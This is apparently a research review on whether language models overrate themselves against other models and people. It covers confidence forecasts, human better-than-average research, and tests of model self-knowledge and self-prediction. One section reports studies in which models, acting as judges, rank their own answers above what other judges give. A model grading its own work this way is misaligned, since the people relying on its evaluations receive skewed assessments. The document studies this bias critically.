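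But the models answered about equally well in every role. A model playing a layman lowered its confidence but kept its knowledge of physics. Suppose a model predicts that it will get 60% of the questions right as itself and 40% as a layman, then gets 50% right in both roles. It would appear to overplace itself by 20 points, but if real laymen would have got 30%, the gap between its forecasts was exactly right. The scores therefore show that models associate confidence with expertise, but they are weak evidence of how accurately models compare themselves with people.

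### Confidence "compared to other LLMs"

An early study, *Do Large Language Models Show Human-like Biases?* (Singh and colleagues, 2024), tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard, on 40 questions about logic, mathematics and common misconceptions. Before and after answering each question, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and then rated its confidence "compared to other LLMs".

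Before answering, six of the nine models gave comparative ratings that averaged above 5.5, the middle of the scale. GPT-4 averaged the highest at 9.2, followed by Bard at 8.4. Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 averaged about 4.6. However, 10 on the standard scale meant "extremely confident" rather than "better than all the others", so a rating above 5.5 doesn't necessarily mean above average. GPT-4 was also a leading model at the time, so its high rating may have been accurate.

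In the averages that Singh and colleagues published for nine models, the ordinary rating before answering fell by 1.2 points from the easiest level of question to the hardest, and the comparative rating fell by 1.1. This difference hardly supports their statement that the comparative ratings fell less than the ordinary ones as the questions became harder. Claude 2 accounts for much of the change, as both of its ratings fell by 4.5 points.

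The drop in comparative ratings resembles the way people rate themselves below average at hard skills. The models also gave both ratings in response to the same prompt, so they may have copied the first rating for the second. GPT-3.5's averages for the two ratings before it answered were almost identical, at 7.5.

All of these models are now obsolete, so their ratings are mainly of historical interest.

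*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) uses the term "relative confidence" for how sure a model is of one question compared with other questions, not for how it rates itself against other models. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their abilities. The researchers tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. To measure relative confidence, they showed a model two questions and asked which one it was more confident of answering. They then scored each question with Elo, the rating system used in chess, treating the questions as players. A high score means the model was surer of that question than of others.

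Such scores can't show whether a model is too confident overall either. In Elo, one question gains the points that another loses, so the average score depends little on how sure the model is. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted accuracy, which would tend to make weak models look overconfident and strong ones underconfident, however confident they actually were. In the study, the strongest models did seem underconfident on this measure.

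The researchers also collected ordinary confidence ratings, which avoid this problem. Models again overestimated themselves more in programming languages they were weak in, such as COBOL, which is evidence of overestimation but not of overplacement.

### Playing against "AI models like you"

The way a model plays a game can also show what it expects of other models. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, used a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the other players choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all work this out and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, which is the best guess only if nearly everyone else also reasons their way to 0. A low guess therefore suggests that a player expects its opponents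 to reason carefully.

Kim asked 28 models to play 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: humans, "other AI models" and "AI models like you". Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, did not change their guesses in the expected way. The table shows results for the other 21.

| Opponents | Median guess |
|---|---|
| Humans | 20 |
| Other AI models | 0 |
| AI models like you | 0 |

The models expected AI opponents to reason further than human ones. Guessing about 20 against humans is sensible, since people in such experiments most often choose between 22 and 33.

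The evidence that models rank themselves above other AI models is much weaker. On the 100-point scale, the models' typical guesses averaged 1.15 points lower against models like themselves than against other AI models, and the median difference was zero. Twelve of the 21 models typically guessed 0 against other AI models and could go no lower. The other nine accounted for the whole difference, with individual gaps ranging from a quarter of a point for Claude Opus 4.1 to 5 points for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus 4. When Kim used average guesses instead of typical ones, 20 of the 21 models guessed lower against models like themselves, so the effect was small but consistent.

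Kim concludes that the models consider themselves the most rational players, followed by other AI models and then humans. But a model could have another reason to guess lower against "AI models like you". If its opponents think exactly as it does, they will all choose the same number, and that number can equal two-thirds of the average only if it is 0. This argument requires only that the players are alike, so a model could follow it without believing that it reasons better than other models.

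If all 28 models had entered one game with their average guesses against other AI models, the overall average would have been 8.6 and the winning number 5.8. The twelve models that typically guessed 0 would have overestimated how carefully their opponents reasoned. Older models such as GPT-3.5, which guessed 47 on average, raise the winning number, but it would still have been above 3 among the 21 models in the table.

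Kim acknowledges that many models had no room to lower their guesses, and that the phrase "like you" and other details of the prompt may have affected the results. The models also never forecast their own chances of winning the game.

### Ratings of finished answers

In many more comparisons, models grade each other's work, but a model can grade its own answers highly without predicting that it will solve more problems than other models.

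Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, studied grading in the payments industry. Five models each explained why some kinds of merchants are riskier than others, for example because of fraud or refunds. Each model then scored all five explanations out of 10, and the researchers averaged ten rounds of scoring. Separately, 26 payments experts scored the same explanations without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the scores for each model's explanation.

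| Model | Its own score | Other models' average | Experts' average | Own score minus other models' | Own score minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 | −0.31 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 | +0.21 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 | +0.71 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 | +0.77 | +1.14 |

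GPT-5.1 seemed to underrate itself compared with the other models' scores, but its scores agreed almost perfectly with the experts'. The models as a group scored the explanations 0.46 points higher than the experts did, so accurate self-grading looked self-critical by comparison. Researchers who use only other models' scores as the standard can mistake a shared bias for the truth.

The comparison with other models also mixes a judge's view of itself with its general strictness. Claude was about as strict with GPT-5.1 as with itself, scoring its own explanation 0.31 points below the other models' average and GPT-5.1's 0.33 points below. Wang and colleagues also found that Gemini and Grok were generous to several models, so at least some of their high scores for themselves reflect generous grading in general.

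When the researchers replaced the models' names with labels such as "Expert 1", all five differences between a model's own score and its peers' kept the same direction but shrank by about a quarter on average. Knowing the author's name therefore explains only part of the differences. But each model wrote only one set of explanations, so the results may depend on those particular texts.

Ranking answers instead of scoring them removes the effect of some judges being stricter than others, because a generous judge can't put every answer first. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which answer. The researchers compared the rank each answer received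 from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven.

All eight models favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). If the others ranked an answer fourth on average, the model that wrote it would typically rank it just above third. The comparison is between rankings of the same answer, so writing good answers does not by itself make a model appear to favour itself. Even models whose answers ranked among the worst ranked them higher than the other models did.

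In a test on 200 of the questions, this preference fell by about 0.09 positions when the authors' names were revealed. The preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, in simulated patient consultations, where the models ranked whole conversations.

These models could have recognised their own writing, but they may also have had consistent tastes. A model that prefers short, cautious medical answers will tend to write them and then rank them highly. Style seems to matter either way, since Chae and colleagues found no clear preference for a model's own unlabelled work after removing differences in writing style and accounting for quality.

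Ansari and colleagues used other models as their standard, and the payments study shows why that matters. Without doctors' rankings of the same answers, it is unclear whether the model that wrote a particular answer or the other seven judges judged it more accurately. The result does show that the judges' disagreements consistently favoured the model that wrote the answer.

A preference of this kind could affect forecasts on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. A model that likes its own style may expect independent graders to like it too, and so overestimate how often they will prefer its answers to a rival's. When success means passing a program's tests, liking the program's style gives the model no reason to expect a higher success rate.

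## When rating oneself above average is reasonable

Most members of a group can be better than its average. Suppose nine AI models each solve 80% of a set of tasks and a tenth solves 30%. The group's mean is 75%, so nine of the ten would be right to rate themselves above average. *Who Are You Trying to Fool?*, a blog post about overconfidence, repeats Shane Frederick's example that more than 99% of people have more legs than average.

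At most half of a group can be above its median. The median of the ten models is 80%, and none of them is above it. In *Overconfidence?*, Benoît and Dubra (2007) therefore reject the mean as a standard for judging whether a group is overconfident.

Averaging the gaps between models, as described earlier, also avoids the problem. Each of the nine stronger models is 5.6 points above the average of the other models, and the weakest is 50 points below it. Correct forecasts of these gaps would therefore add up to zero, even though nine of the ten forecasts would place a model above average.

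A single model that rates itself above average may be right. Researchers often test leading models, and if they ask those models to compare themselves with AI models in general, every model in the test could be above average.

### Knowing less about others

People can also place themselves too high because they know less about others than about themselves. Moore and Healy give the example of someone taking a quiz. Before seeing the questions, she expects everyone, including herself, to score about 50%. Afterwards she has a rough sense of how she did, but it could be wrong, so she moves her estimate of her own score only part of the way towards it. She moves her estimate of other people's scores even less, because her result may reflect her own skill or luck as well as the difficulty of the quiz.

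Each estimate follows the same formula:

estimate = prior + weight × (evidence − prior)

The *prior* is what she expected before the quiz, and the evidence is her sense of her own score. Suppose the prior is 50, the weight is 0.75 for herself and 0.5 for others, and her sense of her score is accurate. The table shows what happens when everyone gets the same score.

| Everyone's score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' scores | Overestimation of own score | Overplacement |
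|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | 70 | −10 | +10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | +10 | −10 |

On the easy quiz, she underestimates her own score but underestimates other people's scores more, so she places herself too high. On the hard quiz, she overestimates her own score but overestimates other people's scores more, so she places herself too low.

The weights depend on where differences in scores come from. Let D be the variance due to the difficulty of quizzes, L the variance due to each person's skill or luck, and E the variance of the error in people's sense of their own scores. If all three follow normal distributions, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives:

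weight for oneself = (D + L) / (D + L + E)

weight for others = D / (D + L + E)

If D is 2 and L and E are both 1, the weights are 0.75 for oneself and 0.5 for others. The weight for others is lower whenever people differ in skill or luck.

She overplaces herself by 10 points on the easy quiz, which is a real error, but she reasoned correctly from what she knew. Her errors would cancel out over many quizzes whose average difficulty matched what she expected. A researcher who used only easy quizzes would find overplacement every time.

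The results of Moore and Healy's experiment with 82 students fit this account. Before seeing a quiz, the students on average expected a score of 5.36 out of 10 for both themselves and another participant. After taking it, they changed their estimates by an average of 3.43 points for themselves and 2.63 for the other person. The students who were least sure of the other person's score made the largest errors when comparing themselves with that person, placing themselves too high on easy quizzes and too low on hard ones. These errors did not shrink over 18 rounds, even though the students saw the correct scores after each quiz. Moore and Healy could not observe how well each student felt they had done, so they could not tell whether the students had revised their estimates by the right amount.

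The account may also explain why smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, yet think they are at less risk than other smokers. If people overestimate the chance of unlikely events, and do so most when judging people they know least about, both beliefs could have the same cause.

Unlike the weighting model of comparative questions, this account explains gaps between separate estimates. It does not explain why gaps are often larger when researchers ask for a direct comparison.

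The exam forecasts that Blandfort and Pawar collected only partly fit this explanation. When AI models forecast from a description of the test, their forecasts were too low for themselves and lower still for AI agents in general, as in the easy quiz. But when the models saw the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy. If they had started with the same expectations for everyone, they should then have forecast higher accuracy for other agents than for themselves, but their forecasts for themselves were still 2 points higher.

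### Why most people can expect to be in the top half

In Moore and Healy's model, overplacement arises because people don't know how easy the quiz is. Benoît and Dubra argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that most people can rate themselves above average without any error of reasoning, and that such ratings alone therefore cannot show overconfidence. Their argument holds even if everyone knows exactly how much skill varies within the group, as long as people are unsure of their own skill.

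Their 2007 working paper illustrates this with three equally common types of driver. In a given period, the chance of causing an accident is zero for highly skilled drivers, 40% for those of medium skill and 80% for those of low skill. Nobody knows their own type at first. With 300 drivers, the expected results are:

| Skill | No accident | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0 | 100 |
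| Medium | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Low | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All drivers | 180 | 120 | 300 |

Of the 180 drivers who have had no accident, 100 are highly skilled, so each has a 56% chance of being highly skilled. These drivers, who make up 60% of the total, can reasonably think that they are probably in the top third. Eighty of them are not, but they have drawn the right conclusion from their records.

As calculated earlier, at least 43% of American drivers wrongly placed themselves in the more skilful half. But their ratings may still have been reasonable given what they knew, just as a forecast of a 60% chance of rain can be reasonable even if the day turns out dry.

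The same reasoning works in reverse for hard skills. Most people who try juggling drop the balls, so each of them has good reason to think they are probably worse than average.

### How many people can claim a place at the top

There is a limit to how many people can reasonably rate themselves near the top. Suppose 100 drivers each say whether they are among the best 30, answering yes if they think the chance is at least 50%. If their beliefs are reasonable, at least half of those who say yes should be right. Only 30 drivers can be right, so at most 60 can say yes. Sixty could say yes if, for example, only the best 30 drivers and 30 others had clean records, and nobody had any other information.

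In general, suppose a share *x* of a large group think they have at least a probability *p* of being in the top share *q*. Then at least *p* × *x* of the group should really be there, which cannot be more than *q*:

p × x ≤ q, so x ≤ q / p

If people place themselves in a top tier whenever they think they have at least a 50% chance of being in it, the share who can reasonably do so is up to twice the share the tier holds. Up to 20% of people can reasonably place themselves in the top tenth, and nearly everyone can place themselves in the top half. If people are certain of their skill, the share who place themselves in a tier can be no larger than the share it holds. The common belief that only half of a group can reasonably claim to be in the top half is therefore correct only if people know their own skill exactly.

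Benoît and Dubra applied this limit to the best-known study of the better-than-average effect, Ola Svenson's 1981 survey of drivers. Svenson asked 80 people in Sweden and 81 in the United States to rank their driving safety or skill against the others in the experiment, in steps of ten percentage points. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (2023), Koppel, Andersson and colleagues repeated the study with 1,203 American drivers. For each question, about 400 of them used a close copy of Svenson's scale. The table shows the percentage of drivers who placed themselves in each top share, including Benoît and Dubra's figures for the Swedish safety ratings.

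| Top share | Limit | Swedish safety, 1981 | American safety, 2019 | American skill, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 5.7 | 18.2 | 12.8 |
| 20% | 40 | 22.8 | 46.5 | 34.5 |
| 30% | 60 | 51.4 | 70.7 | 60.7 |
| 40% | 80 | 65.7 | 86.0 | 76.7 |
| 50% | just under 100 | 77.1 | 93.5 | 91.3 |

The Swedish ratings are all within the limits, and Benoît and Dubra found that the Swedish ratings of skill were too. The Americans in Svenson's study exceeded the limits. At least half placed themselves in the safest 20%, and 46% placed themselves in the most skilful 20%, where the limit is 40%. The figure for skill is therefore 6 points above the limit, compared with 26 points above 20%.

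In the newer American data, the ratings of safety exceed the limit for the top 20%, 30% and 40%. The ratings of skill exceed it only for the top 30%, by less than a point, which could easily be chance. But these drivers, who were online workers, compared themselves with people in their state instead of with each other. If they were safer than other drivers in their states, more of them could reasonably claim a high rank.

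People may also have different ideas of what good driving is. A cautious driver and a fast, precise one could each be better than average by their own standard.

### What people mean by a rank

The limit assumes that people claim a rank when they think they have at least an even chance of deserving it, but they could instead mean that their expected score is at that rank. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, give the example of someone who thinks there is a 45% chance his IQ is 80, a 45% chance it is 110, and a 10% chance it is 115. He has a 55% chance of being above the median of 100, but his expected IQ is 97, so he could reasonably call himself either above or below average.

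Benoît and Dubra show that a reasonable population can produce any set of rankings if people rank themselves by their expected skill. Suppose that out of 1,000 drivers, 990 have a skill of 50, five have a skill of 100 and five have a skill of 0. The five worst drivers learn how bad they are, and the other 995 learn only that they are not among the worst five. Each of those 995, or 99.5% of all drivers, can then reasonably expect to have a skill of 50.25, which is higher than the actual skill of 99.5% of drivers.

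Svenson did not ask people how likely they thought they were to deserve the rank they gave themselves, so even the American answers show overconfidence only if we assume that people thought they had at least an even chance of deserving it.

### Experiments that test for true overconfidence

A better test is to ask people for probabilities. In the example of the 300 drivers, 180 give themselves a 56% chance of being highly skilled and 120 give themselves no chance. The average is one third, which equals the share of highly skilled drivers. In any large group with reasonable beliefs, the average must match the true share in this way, so if the chances people give themselves of being in the top half average well above 50%, the group is overconfident.

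In *True Overconfidence*, Merkle and Weber (2011) asked people how likely they thought they were to rank in each part of the population on several abilities and tasks, instead of asking for a single answer. They found considerable overplacement, in the group as a whole and in individuals, that reasonable use of information could not explain.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore then ran two experiments. In one, 129 people saw sample questions from an easy quiz of logic and mathematics puzzles. Before taking the quiz, they chose whether a $10 prize would depend on their score ranking high enough or on a random draw with known odds. Seventy-four percent chose to bet on finishing in the top half rather than on a draw with a 50% chance of winning. This is within the limit, although it looks like the usual better-than-average effect.

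The other two choices were more demanding. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Bet on own score | Chance of winning the draw | People who bet on their score | Limit | Bettors who ranked high enough | Minimum if beliefs were reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 60 | 64 | 83 | 55 | 60 |
| Top 30% | 50 | 52 | 60 | 33 | 50 |

The number of people who bet on themselves was within the limit both times. But only a third of those who bet on finishing in the top 30% finished there, when at least half should have. Among people with reasonable beliefs, a shortfall that large has a probability below 1%. Those who bet on finishing in the top half also fell short, but that could have been chance. Checking how often the bets won is a test of calibration, and it revealed an error that couldn't be found by counting the bets.

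The choices also support Benoît and Dubra's assumption that people are unsure of their skill. Of those who preferred their own score to a draw with a 50% chance of winning, 22% switched to the draw when that chance rose to 60%.

In the other experiment, 74 students took a five-question practice quiz and then stated their chance of finishing in the top half on a similar quiz of 20 questions. The payment rule rewarded them most, on average, for stating their true belief. Their answers averaged 67%, but the highest reasonable average, allowing for rounding, was about 52%.

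Most of the excess came from students who had done fairly well in practice. The 31 students with perfect practice scores gave themselves, on average, a 71% chance of finishing in the top half, and 71% of them did. The 36 who got three or four questions right gave themselves nearly the same chance, but only about 40% of them finished in the top half.

These results are good evidence of overplacement, but people can bet on themselves for reasons other than confidence. They may enjoy having control over the outcome or want to look capable. Exaggerating also cost little, since a student who overstated their chance by 30 points lost less than 54 cents on average.

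*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* measured how much the wish for control affects people's answers under the kind of payment rule used with these students. People's stated chances were 18% higher than their true beliefs, and motives other than money accounted for at least 68% of what would normally count as overconfidence. If the 74 students exaggerated by the same proportion, their true beliefs averaged about 57%, which is still above 50% but by much less than their answers suggested.

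People may also misunderstand the quiz. If it is easier than they expected, they can place themselves too high for the reason Moore and Healy give. Benoît and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants about earlier scores. A quiz can also depend more on luck than people realise, so fewer skilled people finish near the top. Benoît and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how common overplacement is. They count two other experiments that found it with a proper test, including Merkle and Weber's, and two that did not.

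Bets on hard tasks have produced conflicting results. In 2005, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini had groups vote on whether to award a bonus to the top half of scorers on a vocabulary test or by a die roll with a 50% chance of winning. When the test was hard and the bonus was real money, most people voted for the die, which the researchers took as a sign that people ranked themselves too low.

Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated this part of the experiment online with a test of word analogies. The analysis covered 182 German speakers. In one version of the lottery, each person had a separate 50% chance of winning, as with the die. In the other, there were exactly 50 winners out of 100, matching the test's fixed number of winners. Nearly three quarters voted for the test in each version, so the design of the lottery does not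 seem to explain the original result. The participants were older than those in the original experiment, and they took a different test.

Neither vote shows that people misjudged themselves, because almost any share of a group can reasonably expect to finish in the top half. People explained their votes partly by how well they expected to do, but also by a wish for control and beliefs about how bonuses should be awarded.

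### Measuring AI models one at a time

Psychologists have relied on group percentages because they can't easily measure each person's skill at something like driving. Even in the quiz experiments, each person's rank depended on a single quiz. Researchers can test an AI model on many more tasks and repeat each one. If a model solves 80% of 1,000 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points.

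With success rates this precise for a model and its peers, researchers can calculate that model's overplacement directly instead of inferring it from how many models claim to be above average. That inference would be unreliable because Benoît and Dubra's limits apply to expected shares in large populations. In a group of ten models, chance alone could push the share above the limit.

Researchers can also check one model's claims about its rank many times. Suppose a model gives itself a 70% chance of beating Model B on each of 100 separate sets of tasks, and wins on 45 of them. This would be strong evidence that the model places itself too high. Benoît and colleagues had only one quiz result per person, so they had to combine many people's results to make a similar check.

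However, a researcher may know a model's success rate when the model does not, so a model could overplace itself by 10 points and still have reasoned well from limited information, like the student after the easy quiz. If the model errs only because it knows less about its peers than about itself, it should place itself too low on tasks that are harder than it expected. The error should also disappear once it has seen enough of its own and its peers' results on similar tasks. If the model still places itself too high after that, missing information about its peers does not explain the error.

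## Testing whether self-ratings contain knowledge specific to the model

A model can reasonably rate itself above its peers on easy tasks if it has more information about itself than about them. But a model's forecast of an 80% chance of success may reflect only how easy the question looks for any AI system. The forecast would then contain no *self-specific knowledge*, meaning information about that model that could not come from general knowledge of AI models or of task difficulty.

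If a model's self-ratings contain knowledge specific to that model, they should predict its own results better than they predict other models' results. They should also predict its results better than other models' ratings do. Passing both tests is not enough to show that the ratings contain such knowledge, as the invented example in the table illustrates. The table gives the AUROC, the measure of discrimination described earlier, for each combination of ratings and results.

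| Ratings | Predicting A's results | Predicting B's results |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Model B's | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Model A's ratings predict its own results better than B's results (0.75 against 0.70), and better than B's ratings predict them (0.75 against 0.65). But A's ratings are also 0.10 better than B's at predicting B's results, so A is simply the better judge of difficulty. Both models' ratings predict A's results 0.05 better than B's, so A's results are simply easier to predict. Adding the two self-predictions and subtracting the other two removes both effects:

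(0.75 + 0.60) − (0.70 + 0.65) = 0

Neither model shows any self-specific knowledge. A positive number would mean that the models have an advantage in predicting themselves.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard that Song and others proposed in 2025. A model's reports about itself must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation, not just more reliable than one other model's predictions.

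### Whether the more confident model does better

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before each question, they asked the model to say yes or no to whether it could answer correctly without extra help, such as a relevant passage or a worked solution. They compared these answers with the models' results.

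"Individuated metacognition" is their term for a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question, in a way specific to that model and without trying the question. They looked for it with a measure called *pairwise calibration*, which shows whether the more confident of two models is also the one that does better. For each question, they subtracted one model's confidence from the other's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and did the same with the results. Here is an invented example with four questions:

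| Question | A's confidence | B's confidence | A's result | B's result | Confidence, A − B | Result, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Right | Wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Wrong | Right | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Right | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Wrong | Right | +1 | −1 |

On questions 1 and 2 the more confident model did better, and on question 4 it did worse. Kendall's tau-b, a measure of correlation for rankings with ties, turns this into a single number by comparing the questions two at a time. In three of the six possible pairs, the question with the higher confidence difference also has the higher result difference. In one pair the order is reversed, and each of the other two pairs has a tie on one of the differences. This gives:

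tau-b = (3 − 1) / √(5 × 5) = 0.4

One five is the number of pairs not tied on confidence, and the other is the number not tied on results. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean that differences in confidence do not help predict differences in results. When both models find a question easy and answer it correctly, the differences in confidence and results are both zero, so their shared knowledge of difficulty largely cancels out.

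The average across pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD, which Moran and Whiting turned into a general-knowledge test by removing its reading passages. On OmniMath, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, it was 0.025. Both were higher than chance would produce, but tiny.

To see how high pairwise calibration could have been, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence rating paired with its result. Each model's confidence still predicted its own success as well as before, but its ratings and results were no longer related to those of other models. Pairwise calibration was significantly higher in the shuffled data on every benchmark except MathBench. Most of the information in a model's confidence about its own success therefore also applied to other models.

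Even the small remaining effect may not be self-knowledge. Suppose Model B says no to every question and gets every question wrong. The differences between the models are then just Model A's answers and results, so pairwise calibration will be high if A says yes to the questions it gets right. A could do that just by recognising easy questions. This problem shrinks when the two models are equally accurate, and among such models the effect disappeared on every benchmark except MathBench.

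On MathBench, a set of competition problems, the average was 0.072, and several pairs of models exceeded 0.3. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had special training in reasoning. The median for those pairs was 0.129. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often worked through it first and then reported how that had gone. Moran and Whiting do not count this as metacognition, because the model has used the ability it was supposed to be judging. Working through the problem can still give a model information about itself that it lacks about its peers, so it matters for any comparison of forecasts.

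It is less clear why pairs of reasoning models showed no significant effect, since both models in a pair could learn from their own attempts. The two may seldom have differed in which of these problems they could solve.

The researchers also compared a model's confidence with the consensus of all the models. For each benchmark, they picked a fairly typical model and asked it about each question 20 times, which gave a finer measure of confidence than a single yes or no. The consensus was the share of all models that said yes when asked once. The table shows the AUROC of each measure for predicting the chosen model's results.

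| Benchmark | Model | Its own confidence | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The consensus was better in six of the seven cases and about equal in the other, so a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-4o will solve a problem may do better to ask 20 models than to ask GPT-4o. The result is weaker evidence that GPT-4o has no private information about itself. Averaging many judgements removes much of their random error, so the consensus could predict better even if GPT-4o had some private information. A more direct test would be whether adding GPT-4o's own confidence improves a prediction that already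 uses the consensus.

The models' reasoning contained information that was not reflected in their answers. A simple statistical predictor counted features of the question and the model's reasoning, such as length and words like "maybe". It did better than the model's own confidence on three of the six benchmarks. For Gemini Flash on LegalBench, the predictor's AUROC was 0.788.

The main results also rest on a single yes-or-no rating per question. A model with 95% confidence in one answer and 60% in another would probably give a yes for both, so the results could have missed small amounts of knowledge specific to the model.

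### Training one model to predict another's success

A model may have information about itself that it expresses only after being trained to. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, the exam-style test.

When the predictors could see Llama's answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging whether they were right. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama gets 78.3%, so Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's better judgments to its knowing more of the material, which helped more in marking the answers than having written them.

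With the answers hidden, the models had to forecast success, and Qwen lost most of its advantage. Llama's predictions about its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama's success were right 78.2% of the time. The two models were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's success. But if Llama's success rate in the experiment was close to its usual one, always predicting that Llama would succeed would have been right about 78% of the time. Both models could therefore have reached their scores on Llama with little knowledge of the questions or of Llama.

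The study's other findings are stronger evidence that a record of past results is more useful than self-knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models, including the much larger Llama3-70B. When shown Llama's answers, Qwen predicted which were right with an AUROC 0.265 higher than that of Llama's own confidence. It also predicted better than versions of Qwen trained only on the results of the model they were predicting. Such records can still contain information specific to each model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that another model's record works somewhat less well than a model's own, because it shows which problems are hard but not where the model being predicted tends to fail.

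Models often succeed and fail on the same questions, which can hide any advantage they have in predicting their own success. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of similar-sized models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On these questions, a signal that predicts one model's success will also predict the other's.

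Ashuach and colleagues trained some probes to predict a model's success from its own internal activity and others to predict it from another model's activity on the same question. Across all questions, the probes using the model's own activity did not consistently predict better. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, they had a small but statistically significant advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the other probes' AUROC and a perfect score. On mathematics questions, they had no advantage even when only one model answered correctly.

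This fits the fact that whether a model remembers an obscure fact depends partly on its particular training, while a hard calculation tends to be hard for every model. The advantage on factual questions may be exaggerated, because any signal that the other model will succeed points the wrong way on the questions the researchers selected. A probe can also find information that the model does not use when asked for a forecast.

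### Predicting what a model will say

The best-known evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves concerns their ability to predict their own answers, rather than their chances of success. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might see the start of a sentence and have to predict the second character of its continuation, or see a business decision and say whether it would choose the option that made more money. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

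Before special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on new kinds of task.

| Predictor | Predicting GPT-4o | Predicting Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
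| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama 70B | 36.6 | 48.5 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so neither GPT-4o's greater general ability nor one model being easier to predict can explain the result. The subtraction used above gives an average advantage of about 15 percentage points per model. More data did not remove this advantage, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

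In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorised a description of itself.

Binder and colleagues suspect that a model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why the ability failed on longer outputs, such as when a model had to name the main character of a story it would write. The result also has limited bearing on forecasts of success, since a model could correctly predict that it would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia and still fail to identify the answer as wrong. However, the researchers cite a 2022 experiment by Saurav Kadavath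 and others as some evidence that a model also judges its own knowledge better than another model with the same training judges it.

Later tests of self-prediction have had mixed results. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. They scored each model against a rule that always predicts the most common or average outcome, whatever the example. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the rule, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

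One kind of question asked the model how likely it was to answer correctly. The standard version also revealed the correct answer, so the model was not making an ordinary forecast. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave itself a 60% chance of choosing the correct option, but it had chosen that option in none of five attempts.

Training that rewarded accurate self-predictions raised the average scores of three open models. To see whether the models had learned about themselves in particular, Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict each other. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting themselves on questions about how often an edit would change their answers. The researchers say they did not set out to establish whether models have special access to their own workings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026)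 tested for this with small Qwen and Llama models and found no advantage for self-prediction.

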